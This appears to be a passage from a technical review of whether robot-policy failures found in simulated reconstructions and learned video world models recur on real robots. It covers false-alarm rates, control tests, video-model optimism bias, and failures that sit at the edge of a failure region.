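In the drawer task, most of the loss seems to come from opening the drawer. Starting the simulation with the drawer already open raised π0.5's success from 20% to 76%. If the steps are independent, π0.5 opened the simulated drawer only about 26% of the time. The real robot completed the whole task 60% of the time, so it must have opened the drawer at least that often. The simulated drawer's friction and damping were guesses from a language model, so the problem may lie in the simulated physics rather than the visuals.

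The PolaRiS results are probably worse than a typical user would get. *SimFoundry* uses its own scenes and omits the short training on simulated images that PolaRiS recommends. A version of π0.5 with that training succeeded more often, but a team that plans to deploy the original policy would be testing a different one if it used that version.

The PolaRiS scenes reused *SimFoundry*'s object models and ran the same policies, so the difference between 88% and 4% success at putting a marker in a cup must come mostly from the background, the tabletop, the rendering or the simulator settings. Errors in the surroundings alone can apparently make a good policy fail in simulation.

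Sato and colleagues found a smaller bias. They ran three policies on two tasks, with matching object positions in simulation and on the robot. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons and equal in the sixth. With 15 trials per policy and task, each of the five gaps amounts to only one or two trials, but all five were in the same direction.

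Reconstructions can also overestimate success. Hickok's scanned test bed did so for all five systems. In *SimFoundry*, a policy trained entirely in simulation to throw away trash succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts and none of the real ones. Adding three variants of the objects to its training data raised real success to 45% while simulated success stayed about the same, so the original policy had probably learned details specific to the reconstruction.

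The bias therefore depends partly on where a policy's training data came from. A policy trained on real images can fail in simulation because the simulated images differ from its training data. If the policy was trained in the reconstruction, it has already adapted to the reconstruction's errors, so a search there may find almost no failures.

### How pessimism produces false alarms

A pessimistic simulator must produce false alarms, because it reports more failures than the real robot has. Let s be the simulated failure rate and r the real one over the same range of scenes. Even if every real failure coincided with a simulated one, only r out of s could recur, so

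share of simulated failures that are false alarms ≥ (s − r) ÷ s

π0 failed to stack dishes in 66% of simulated attempts but in none of 25 real ones. The 95% interval for the real failure rate extends to 13%, so at least 80% of the simulated failures were false alarms, and possibly all of them.

The same bias does more damage to a good policy than to a bad one. Here is the effect of a simulator that is 10 points too pessimistic:

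| Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate | Minimum share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 12% | 83% |

In Sato and colleagues' task of placing a block in a bowl, π0.5 failed in 2 of 15 real trials after training on 100 human demonstrations. A success rate 7 to 14 points lower in simulation would mean three or four simulated failures, at least one or two of them false alarms. The number of false alarms could be higher if the real and simulated failures happened in different scenes. The object positions matched, so the team could have counted how many failures recurred, but the paper reports only success rates.

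### Testing the reconstruction on a scene the robot can handle

A control test measures this error directly. The team finds a real scene in which the policy reliably succeeds, reconstructs it in simulation, and runs the same policy with the same camera positions, object positions and instruction. Any failure in simulation is then evidence of a reconstruction error.

The published results already contain four such tests, because the real robot succeeded every time in four of the 29 combinations. DreamZero, a policy in the table, predicts future camera images along with its actions.

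| Real success of 100% | Failures in *SimFoundry* | Failures in PolaRiS |
|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware, π0 | 66% | 100% |
| Stack dishware, π0.5 | 36% | 92% |
| Cup in bowl, π0.5 | 8% | 64% |
| Cup in bowl, DreamZero | 8% | 32% |

On this evidence, searching for failures in *SimFoundry*'s cup scene could be worthwhile, but searching its dishware scene would mostly produce false alarms. The two policies also failed at very different rates in the dishware scene, so each policy needs its own test.

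Ten successes in ten real attempts are still compatible with a real failure rate of up to 28%, so a few failures in simulation are only weak evidence that the simulator is wrong.

Passing the test at the original camera position doesn't show that the reconstruction is accurate elsewhere. A team should therefore repeat the test with the real camera at the edges of the planned range before searching over camera angles, and with the objects at the corners of the table before searching over object positions.

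If the policy fails the test, replaying the motor commands from a successful real attempt helps find the cause. The replay does not use the camera images, so if it succeeds where the policy failed, the images are the likely problem. If the replay also fails, the contact shapes or physical properties may be wrong. But a replay cannot correct for an object that is a few millimeters out of place, so a failed replay is weaker evidence than a successful one.

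### A strange visual failure that was real

A failure that looks like a rendering problem can still be real. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* first placed mirrors in a simulator, where the average success rates of five policies fell by 11 to 57 percentage points. Some robots reached for reflections. On a mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and then raised the gripper in 96% of episodes, compared with none on the ordinary table.

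An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the team repeated the simulated tests for two policies with matte panels of the same size. In 120 matched comparisons of two mirrors with two panels, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 42 cases and only with the panels in three, so reflections caused most of the additional failures with mirrors.

On the real Franka arm, a single upright mirror reduced π0.5's success rate from 77.5% to 52.5% and FastWAM's from 60% to 30%. These drops were roughly half as large as those from the mirrored tabletop described earlier, which lowered each policy's success rate by 50 percentage points. The effect depended on the task. π0.5 put produce in a basket equally well with and without the upright mirror, but both policies failed every block-stacking attempt on the mirrored tabletop, after succeeding 80% of the time without mirrors.

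This is good evidence that a visual weakness found in simulation can exist on hardware, but it doesn't provide a reproduction rate. The simulated and real tests used different policies, people chose the mirror positions, and nobody repeated the matte-panel test on the real arm. A general weakness with reflections carried over to hardware, rather than a particular failed scenario.

A search in a Gaussian-splat copy of the room would probably miss this weakness. The splats store reflections as they were during the scan, so if the search moved a cup, the cup's reflection would stay where it was.

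### Editing photographs instead of rebuilding the scene

A team can avoid reconstruction by editing real camera images. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboART, which starts with images from the beginning of ordinary episodes. An image-editing model changes one condition, for example by adding a trash can beside the workspace. It makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.

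The policy then processes the edited image, but the robot doesn't move. RoboART takes the list of numbers that the policy computes internally from the image and measures how far it lies from the lists for similar ordinary images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, RoboART flags the image as an anomaly. The predicted success rate for a changed condition is

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged

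The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, RoboART sets the threshold so that it flags 35% of ordinary images. If the same threshold flags 80% of the images with a changed tabletop, RoboART predicts 20% success.

Majumdar and colleagues compared such predictions with more than 500 real trials of two policies under twelve changed conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. If they spread 500 trials evenly, each policy made about 21 attempts per condition, and chance alone would throw off the measured success rates by roughly 7 to 9 points on average. The 10-point error is therefore about as low as this experiment could show.

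Some of RoboART's predictions were not obvious. For example, it correctly predicted that changing the table height would affect one policy much more than having a person stand near the table. In real tests, changing the height by a few centimeters cut that policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

The team also collected new training data under the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance. Success under those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, which suggests that RoboART had found conditions worth fixing. But success also rose two- to fivefold under some conditions without new data, so part of the gain probably came from more varied data in general.

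RoboART is much less informative about a single scenario. For one image, it gives only a distance and a flag, and the robot would not necessarily fail on an unusual image. The threshold makes the number of flagged ordinary images match the number of ordinary failures, but the flagged images may not come from the episodes that failed. A flaw in the edited image can also cause a flag, as can a contradiction between two camera views, because RoboART edits each view separately.

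RoboART also cannot detect a change that leaves the image the same, such as a heavier cup or a more slippery handle. Because it uses only the first image of an episode, it cannot predict whether the robot will miss the cup, drop it or knock it over. Predicting that requires images of what happens after the robot starts to move, which video world models generate.

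## Do failures found inside learned video models recur on real robots?

Some failures do recur on real robots, but nobody seems to have published how often. In two published cases, Google DeepMind found unsafe robot behavior inside a video world model and saw the same behavior on a real robot, but it did not report how many cases it tried. Most other studies compare only success rates. In the most detailed comparison of failures, video models often got the kind of failure and its timing wrong.

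### Running a policy on predicted frames

A rollout in a video world model starts with one image from each of the robot's cameras. The policy uses the images and the instruction to output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. The video model then uses the latest images and the chunk to generate the frames that the cameras would record during those movements. The policy acts on the last of these frames, and the loop repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

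*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system built on the text-to-video model Veo 2. Veo compresses video into a smaller set of numbers and generates new video by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The team trained it further on robot recordings so that it follows a given sequence of robot poses, and tiled four camera views into one picture to keep them consistent. The policies output one second of movement at a time, so an 8-second rollout takes about eight rounds if the robot finishes each second of movement before starting the next.

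Each round starts from frames the model generated itself, so errors carry over. If every round had a 3% chance of introducing a serious error, 78% of eight-round rollouts would have none, but only 40% of 30-round rollouts would. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by training its video model partly on the model's own imperfect predictions. The training also includes real frames, because a model trained only on its own output follows the robot's actions less closely.

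The judge adds errors too. A video contains no object coordinates for a rule to check, so a model has to judge whether the robot succeeded. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), which describes an early version of the system now called WorldGym, used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. On real videos from the RT-1 robot dataset, GPT-4o correctly labeled 81% of the successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and such a judge catches all ten failures. The judge would also label about 17 successes as failures, so 63% of the reported failures would be false alarms even if every generated frame were perfect.

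Newer judges probably do better. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs WorldGym with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but still shows it only the first, middle and last frames of each rollout. Three frames may be enough to show whether the cup ended up in the bowl, but they often won't show how the robot dropped it.

### Eighty scenes and eight versions of a policy

Choromanski and colleagues checked their predictions against more than 1,600 real trials on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of one VLA on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the objects' positions, the surroundings and the wording of the instruction (including typos and other languages) to make 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated rollout started from the first real camera images and lasted 8 seconds, and a person marked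 it as a pass or a fail.

The predicted success rates ranked the eight versions well and rose roughly linearly with the real ones, but they were too low, so some of the predicted failures must have been false alarms, as with the pessimistic reconstructions. If every version attempted every combination, the team has 640 matched pairs of simulated and real rollouts, enough to count the false alarms directly, but the paper reports the comparison as success rates.

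The team then tested scenes unlike the training data. The changes were a colored cloth on the table, a small or large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. An image-editing model made these changes in the overhead picture, and a second version of Veo generated the other three camera views to match. To check the predictions, people rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects.

For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. If these figures cover just the four kinds of change, they are weaker evidence than they seem, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. An MMRV of 0.06 could result from predicting the wrong order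 for one pair of conditions whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points.

In the generated videos, many failures with unfamiliar objects also seemed to happen because the policy reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which was in its training data. A developer could respond by collecting more data with new objects. But the paper doesn't report how often the real robot made the same mistake, so the apparent match in failure mode is unmeasured.

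### A hand, a laptop and a pair of scissors

The study's safety tests come closest to the question of whether failures recur. The team generated pairs of a tabletop image and a user request, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model that handles text and images, filter them. A scene stayed in only if it met three conditions:

- It contained a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass.
- Recognizing the danger required both the image and the request.
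- The request left something open, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it, or a person was in the workspace.

The team left out requests that are dangerous from their wording alone, such as pouring bleach over electronics, because a separate filter can block them without running the policy.

In two published cases, a team recreated a scene from a video model with real props and reports that the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. In the first, the user says "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand is close to the block, and the robot reaches for the block and touches the hand. In the second, the user asks the robot to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and the robot closes the lid without moving them.

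These results meet the weakest standard for reproduction, which is at least one failure on the real robot, and the failures apparently occurred in the same mode as in the video model. They don't establish a reproduction rate, because the main text doesn't report how many scenes passed the filter, how many led to unsafe behavior in the video model, how many the team tried with props, or how many of those turned out to be safe. The two confirmed cases could have come from two attempts or fifty. The project website shows more unsafe scenes, but calculating a rate would still require the number of attempts.

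There is no baseline either. A policy that never reacts to scissors will close the lid on them nearly every time, so almost any such scene would have exposed the problem. Finding the failure therefore depended mostly on generating the scene, and the video model only had to show the robot closing the lid.

Predicting the arm's motion is also the easy part, because the model receives the robot's poses as input and mainly has to draw the arm where the commands put it. Quevedo and colleagues found that their video model followed arm movements closely but often got the objects wrong. In the laptop case, the model did not need to predict whether the screen would break.

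### Vanishing oranges and invented successes

Video models do worst when the robot makes contact with objects. In one of the Veo rollouts, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. In Quevedo and colleagues' videos, an orange vanishes and another object turns into something else. The researchers suggest that the model has few examples of contact to learn from because contact takes up only a small share of the frames in robot recordings. When a policy fails because an object vanished, the failure comes from the video model rather than the policy.

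Video models also make the opposite mistake. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. Many video models still showed the task succeeding. Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias and found it across the twelve model configurations they tested. Models that produced better-looking video could still have this bias.

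They explain it by the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations. In simplified form, the model weighs two things:

probability of a video ∝ (how common it is after this first image) × (how well it fits the actions)

If nearly every recording that starts with a gripper above a mug ends with the mug lifted, the video model can generate a lifted mug even when the grip is too weak. A search for failures inside the model would then miss this one.

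Quevedo and colleagues measured both kinds of error with one policy, OpenVLA. They compared their video model with LIBERO, a physics simulator, so the results show agreement with another simulator, not with a real robot. They had trained the video model partly on OpenVLA's rollouts. They added random noise to the policy's actions to produce unfamiliar behavior. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

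| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% | 71% of predicted failures are false |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% | 36% of predicted failures are false |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% | 39% of predicted failures are false |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% | 37% of predicted failures are false |
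| OpenVLA with mild noise | 9% | 50% | 45% of LIBERO's failures are missed |
| OpenVLA with medium noise | 6% | 28% | 23% of LIBERO's failures are missed |
| OpenVLA with strong noise | 0% | 12% | 12% of LIBERO's failures are missed |

Many of these rates have standard errors of 10 points or more, so the last column is rough. But in every row of each group, the video model made familiar policies look worse than they were and erratic ones look better. The ranking stayed the same in both groups, but a search would return too many failures from ordinary behavior and too few from the strange behavior it was meant to find.

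The rollouts are also too short to show some failures. An 8-second video cannot show a one-minute task failing at its last step. Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent video of a minute or more as a goal they have not yet reached.

### What a correlation of 0.989 leaves open

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a small video model that produces longer rollouts, running for more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. For each task, they trained it on about 600 episodes of play, in which a person moves the robot around without having to complete a task. They then tested several versions of four kinds of policy on four tasks, using the same 20 starting positions per task in the video model and on the real robot. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, though the video model slightly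 overestimated performance in three of the four tasks.

All 20 starting positions came from the range covered by the training data. This is sensible for comparing policies, but the test provides no evidence about positions outside that range, where a failure search would be most useful.

RoboWorld has the most impressive agreement with real-world results. Jeon and colleagues took the first camera images of real episodes from RoboArena, a shared real-world benchmark, and ran the same eight policies from those images in a video model for 30 seconds. Across 4,186 rollouts, the policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard.

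Each score averages about 520 rollouts. The correlation rose as the team added more rollouts, which would be expected if errors in single rollouts partly cancel out. As with other simulators, accurate averages are weak evidence that predictions are accurate for the individual scenes a search returns.

RoboWorld's scoring also protects the ranking from the video model's errors. The judge, again GPT-4o, uses the two fixed cameras to score progress from 0 to 5. It also checks the wrist camera's view for physical impossibilities, because most of them appear there. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then disappears, the policy keeps credit for its progress. A failure search could use the same check to discard corrupted rollouts, but someone would first need to measure how often the check is wrong.

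The simulated and real rollouts share a policy, a task and a first image, so they could be compared one by one. The paper shows one such match, in which a policy called PaliGemma Fast picks the wrong object both in the video model and on the real robot. As with the hand and the laptop, the mistake is in where the robot goes, and none of these three matches depends on a slipping grasp or a tipping cup.

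Other evaluations offer even less to compare. WorldGym uses real-world success rates for 17 tasks rather than outcomes of single scenes. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports more than 324,000 rollouts with seven video models, but it too mainly examines how well the models predict a policy's quality.

### The wrong failure at the wrong stage

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same policies failed in up to seven video models and in a reference environment, starting from matching scenes. The reference was LIBERO, RoboTwin or, for two tasks, a real G1 humanoid robot. Two experts labeled each failure by stage and type. A planning failure means going for the wrong object or doing steps in the wrong order, and an execution failure means doing the right step badly, such as missing a grasp.

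The table gives results for five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks. The reference is a physics simulator, which the team ran twice to see how much results vary by chance.

| | Best video model | Worst video model | RoboTwin run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.94 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 16 points | 34 points | 6 points |
| Correlation of failures at each stage | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.90 |

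Of these models, DW05 had the best correlation for success rates but scored only 0.05 for stages, so it was almost no help in telling at which step each policy tends to fail. The success correlations are far below RoboWorld's partly because Zhang and colleagues calculate them within each task, where fewer errors cancel out.

One task requires the robot to arrange three blocks by size. In RoboTwin, FastWAM failed at grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and at placing a block in 16%. In the video model DreamDojo, these rates were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would collect training data for placing blocks when the policy needs more help with grasping the small one.

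In a LIBERO task with a can of soup, DreamDojo predicted that π0.5 would fail to grasp the can in every attempt, but this happened in 18% of attempts in LIBERO. Because DreamDojo predicted the failure every time, its reproduction rate equals the 18% baseline, for a lift of 1. The weakness is real, but DreamDojo's predictions provided no information about when it occurs.

If video models are better at predicting where a robot goes than what happens on contact, their planning failures should match those on real robots more closely than their execution failures do. The evidence for this is weak. Planning failures had the higher correlation in four of the seven models, and execution failures had the higher correlation in the other three.

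The video models were also poor at predicting which small changes matter. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of neighboring RoboTwin scenes in which the success rate differed sharply, then measured each pair again with new rollouts. When they turned a bottle by another 20 degrees, for example, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Two video models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

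Across all pairs, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. The choice of steep pairs explains some of this, since it is hard to overestimate a drop from 100% to 0%, but it doesn't explain errors in direction. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for rotation and 76% for size. Guessing would get about half right. A search that moves step by step toward harder scenes would often go the wrong way.

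Part of the problem may be that in six of the seven models, software calculates the arm's position from the policy's own commands. A real arm stops if a drawer jams, but in a rollout from one of these models, the policy may receive a position that shows the arm moving as planned.

### No counted search so far

No published study appears to have run an automatic search inside a video world model and then counted how many of the failures it found recur on hardware. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) lists this kind of stress-testing as future work. In the Veo safety tests, the team generated and filtered the scenes first, and the paper describes no step that uses the outcomes to create harder ones, so the tests were not a full search. The lack of such a step probably made the results more reliable, because it avoided selecting for the video model's worst errors.

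Searching a learned video model for failures takes a manageable amount of computing time. RoboWorld's 4,186 rollouts took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about a minute and a half each. At that rate, a search with 10,000 rollouts would take around 240 hours, and several processors could share the work.

Researchers could get a first estimate from existing data, without any new robot time. Zhang and colleagues collected 400 rollouts on the real G1, with counterparts in six video models and labels for the type and stage of each failure. Counting how many predicted failures also happened on the robot, and how many had the same labels, would give a baseline reproduction rate for ordinary scenes. The rate for scenes picked by a search would probably be lower.

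## Why do some failures vanish when the scene changes slightly?

Some failures occur only in a narrow range of conditions, and a real scene never matches its simulated copy exactly. In the RoboTwin example from Zhang and colleagues, turning a bottle 20 degrees made a reliable policy fail. A technician who rebuilds a scene near the boundary of the failure range can easily place the bottle just outside it, and the robot then succeeds. These boundary failures are real weaknesses of the policy, but hardware tests often miss them, and some search methods are especially likely to return them.

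### Slipping objects and switching policies

Contact can change abruptly. Two fingers that each press on a mug with force F can hold it only if friction supports its weight:

2 × μ × F ≥ m × g

Here μ is the friction coefficient, m is the mug's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a half-kilogram mug and a force of 5 newtons, the limit is μ = 0.49. The mug stays in the gripper at μ = 0.50 and slides out at 0.48, although the policy does the same thing both times.

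Real friction is also hard to repeat. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, reports that pushes have different results even when the differences between them are too small for the robot to sense or control. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018) finds simple mechanical explanations for most of this variation, so seemingly identical pushes differ mainly in conditions that nobody measured.

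Policies can also switch abruptly between strategies, since many have learned several good ways to do a task, such as grasping an object from above or from the side. *SEAM* (2026) explains that a policy that generates its movements from random noise may pick one strategy for one action chunk and an incompatible one for the next, even if the camera images are similar. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026), a humanoid's starting pose also affected which hand it used for the same arrangement of objects.

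A policy that corrected small errors quickly would be less sensitive to small changes in the scene. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) added small errors to a policy's actions and measured whether they grew or shrank. The errors did not reliably shrink, whether the policy finished its current chunk as planned or replanned after the error. A difference of a few millimeters at the start of a rollout can therefore affect how it ends.

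### The chance of landing inside

Suppose a search finds a failure with a mug at a certain position. The policy always fails within a distance w on either side of that position and never fails outside it. If the technician's placement error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the chance of placing the mug inside the failure region is

P = 2Φ(w/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For w = 2 mm and s = 5 mm, Φ(0.4) is 0.655, so P is only 31%. For w = 10 mm, it is 95%.

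If a failure depends on several independent quantities, the technician has to get all of them right, and the chance of doing so is the product of the chances for each one. An upright mug on a table has three such quantities (two for position and one for rotation), and an object free to tilt and rise has six.

| w ÷ s | 1 quantity | 2 quantities | 3 quantities | 6 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
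| 0.4 | 31% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 68% | 47% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 95% | 91% | 87% | 76% |

Only quantities that affect the failure count. If the mug slips at any rotation, rotation costs nothing.

Real failure regions rarely have sharp edges, so a policy can succeed inside one and fail outside it. If the policy fails 90% of the time inside the region and 10% outside, and the physical scene has a 31% chance of landing inside, the policy will fail in about 35% of physical trials. That is far below the simulated 90%, but still 3.5 times the rate outside the region.

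The formula also assumes a new, independent placement error in every trial. Suppose the reconstruction puts the mug 5 mm from its true position, and the technician repeats that position to within 1 mm. With w = 2 mm, each trial has about a 0.1% chance of landing in the failure region, so the policy could easily succeed 20 times in a row and lead the technician to conclude wrongly that the failure doesn't exist. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid training, reuses the same starting layouts for every model because small differences in placement can change a task's difficulty considerably. This makes sense for comparing policies, but repeating a layout just outside a failure region is unlikely to reveal the failure. To look for a boundary failure, the technician should deliberately vary the placement.

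Errors in perception have a similar effect. *Play2Perfect* (2026) trains assembly policies with artificial errors of 1 cm and 5 degrees in the object's estimated pose. Its policies failed in 18 of 60 real trials. The team could tell when the tracker had lost the object completely, but not whether smaller tracking errors contributed to the other failures. If tracking errors have a standard deviation of 10 mm and add to placement errors of 5 mm, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 5²) = 11 mm. The chance of hitting the region with w = 10 mm then drops from 95% to 63%.

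### Hard to hit, or not there at all?

A boundary failure and a simulator artifact can look the same in a hardware test, because in both cases the simulated robot fails and the real one succeeds. Shifting the scene by a few millimeters can make the real robot reproduce a boundary failure, but no shift will make it reproduce an artifact.

Testing nearby positions on hardware can show whether a failure is real if it depends on few quantities. If it depends on one, and each new placement has a 31% chance of triggering it, ten placements would all miss a real failure only 2% of the time. If it depends on three such quantities, all ten would miss it 74% of the time, so ten successes would be weak evidence that the failure isn't real.

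Shifting the object in simulation takes less effort, but it only measures how wide the failure region is. The contact error that threw cans out of baskets affected many different can positions, so a failure that persists under small shifts can still be an artifact. Running the scene in a second simulator tests whether the failure depends on the first simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for driving failures that occur in both of two simulators. This should remove errors peculiar to one simulator, but it probably also removes some narrow, real failures, because two simulators rarely put the edge of a failure region in exactly the same place.

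Reducing the number of conditions the technician has to match also helps. Delta debugging deletes parts of a failing test and keeps each deletion if the failure persists. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) adapted it to systems in which repeated runs of the same test can give different results. They tried it in simulation on an elevator controller and a small wheeled robot. In all six elevator scenarios, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing steps that added randomness without causing the failure.

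Deleting an irrelevant bowl from a scene doesn't change the mug's position in the failure region. But reducing the mug's displacement until the failure only just occurs moves the mug to the edge of that region, where a slight change can make the failure vanish.

### Smallest change, worst rollout or worst average

Some searches look for the smallest change to a normal scene that makes the policy fail. The scene they return lies on the edge of a failure region, because otherwise a slightly smaller change would have been enough. About half of placement errors then undo the failure, however large the region is. If the failure needs two conditions at once, such as a mug far enough to the right and turned far enough, the smallest change can lie at a corner of the region, where the policy still fails for only a quarter of the errors.

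The size of the smallest change that causes a failure is still a useful measure of robustness. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) measures the weakest push that makes a walking robot fall, and a controller that withstands harder pushes is clearly better. But the weakest push is a poor choice for a demonstration on hardware.

A second kind of search keeps the worst single rollout, so its results partly reflect bad luck. If a policy fails 5% of the time in every scene, one rollout in each of 1,000 scenes produces about 50 failures, and none of those scenes is harder than the rest.

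A third kind of search shifts each scene at random many times and keeps the scene with the worst average result. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) shows that the quickest way to see a failure is to repeat the starting condition with the highest failure probability. If that probability is p, the expected number of trials is 1/p, or 3.2 at 31% and 1.05 at 95%. On hardware, the probability has to include placement error, so the search should average over that error.

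Suppose a search can slide a mug up to 100 mm from its normal position. Between 20 and 24 mm, the arm always knocks the mug off the table. Between 60 and 100 mm, the mug slips in 90% of rollouts, which is a milder failure. The policy succeeds everywhere else. The placement error is again 5 mm.

| The search returns | Position | Real failure rate there |
|---|---|---|
| the smallest change that fails | 20 mm | 29% |
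| the most severe single rollout | 20 to 24 mm | 29% to 31% |
| the highest average failure rate under random shifts | about 80 mm | 90% |

Without the narrow strip, the first search would return 60 mm, where the real failure rate is 45%. Moving the mug another 10 mm into the region would raise that rate to 88%.

The shape search by Goel and colleagues is of the third kind. In each grasping attempt, the object started up to 2 cm off center in each direction and turned by up to 45 degrees. A shape that causes failure in only one exact pose gets a good average score, so the search discards it. The hardware trials also used random poses, which may partly explain why the printed shapes failed so consistently. But the search never tested small variations of the shape it chose, so a plug with a slightly different bend might work well.

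Goel and colleagues also tested a version that limits the average distance the handle points can move. With this limit, the average drop in success shrank from 76% to 58% for grasping and from 99% to 45% for drawers with hand-picked handles. The search still looks for the lowest average success within the limit, so it can continue past the first failure it finds.

Another drawback of searching for one worst case is that the search tends to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. *RADIUM* (2024) samples many different failures instead. Sampling also usually favors wide failure regions, because it lands in them more often.

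### RoboGate's map of slippery and heavy objects

A search can also target the edge to map it, as *ROBOGATE* does for a scripted pick-and-place controller in simulation. Its first stage spread 20,000 attempts evenly over the possible conditions. Half used a Franka arm and varied eight parameters: friction, mass, center of mass, size, shape, placement, number of obstacles and error in the joint positions. The other half used a UR5e arm with a suction gripper and varied five.

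The program then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and kept the part where the Franka succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The second stage ran 10,000 more Franka attempts inside these narrower ranges, with extra attempts on slippery objects of at least half a kilogram. The success rate rose from 33% in the first stage to 64% in the second.

This targeting is crude. A bin with 50% success may contain rough objects that the arm nearly always lifts and slippery ones that it nearly always drops, with few scenes close to an edge. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a statistical model to all the parameters together. If the model's predicted failure probability in a scene is f, one of their rules favors scenes where

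f × (1 − f)

is large, with a bonus for uncertainty. The product is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and only 0.09 at f = 0.9. Early in the search, the rule also favors conditions that are common in operation.

From the Franka attempts, *ROBOGATE* derives a formula for the friction μ at which an object of mass m (in kilograms) has a 50% chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400m)

The result is 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the second. Above about 1.4 kilograms, no friction value in the tested range is enough.

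The boundary between success and failure is fairly gradual. For the 100-gram object, the fitted model predicts 30% success at a friction of 0.19 and 70% at 0.66. The model averages over the other parameters, which smooths out any sharp boundary in a particular scene.

No one has tested this map on a real robot yet. *ROBOGATE* plans 500 attempts on a real Franka to check whether the formula holds. It also tested seven VLAs in its 68 scenarios, and all of them failed every time, so it had no boundary to map for those policies.

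### Using a map whose single points don't recur

A boundary map can be right about a trend even if a particular failure on it never recurs. A team can test the trend by giving the real robot objects with low, medium and high friction and checking whether it drops fewer of them as friction rises. Placement errors of a few millimeters matter little in such a test. *ROBOGATE* predicts that trends will transfer to hardware better than exact thresholds, which seems likely. Position maps can be tested the same way. *RoboLab* (2026) found in simulation that success was most likely for objects about half a meter from the robot's base, and a team could check that with a few dozen real attempts at different distances.

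Maps also help to estimate risk, because the overall failure rate is an average over all conditions:

overall failure rate = Σ (how common a condition is × failure rate in that condition)

A small error in an edge's position changes this sum only slightly, even though it reverses the result in scenes next to the edge.

Another use is setting operating limits, which have to account for how parameters combine. For the Franka, *ROBOGATE* suggests friction above 0.49, mass below 0.94 kilograms and small joint errors. An object with a friction of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kilograms meets the first two limits, but the fitted model predicts only 35% success, averaged over the other parameters.

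A map can also guide data collection. *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation* (2026) finds the conditions in which a policy's actions differ most from a human demonstrator's and collects more demonstrations near those conditions.

### Are brittle failures worth the robot time?

There is a good case for ignoring failures that vanish when the scene changes slightly. A failure that needs three quantities to match, each with a 31% chance, appears about once in 33 placements. Retraining on that exact scene may only move the edge of the failure region by a few millimeters.

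These failures still matter because a deployed robot tries far more placements than any technician. Suppose a robot picks up 2,000 mugs a day from random positions along a 400 mm shelf. A failure region 4 mm wide would affect 1% of them, or 20 mugs a day. If the failure also requires a second condition that holds 1% of the time, the robot would drop one mug every five days. With a third such condition, it would drop one every 500 days.

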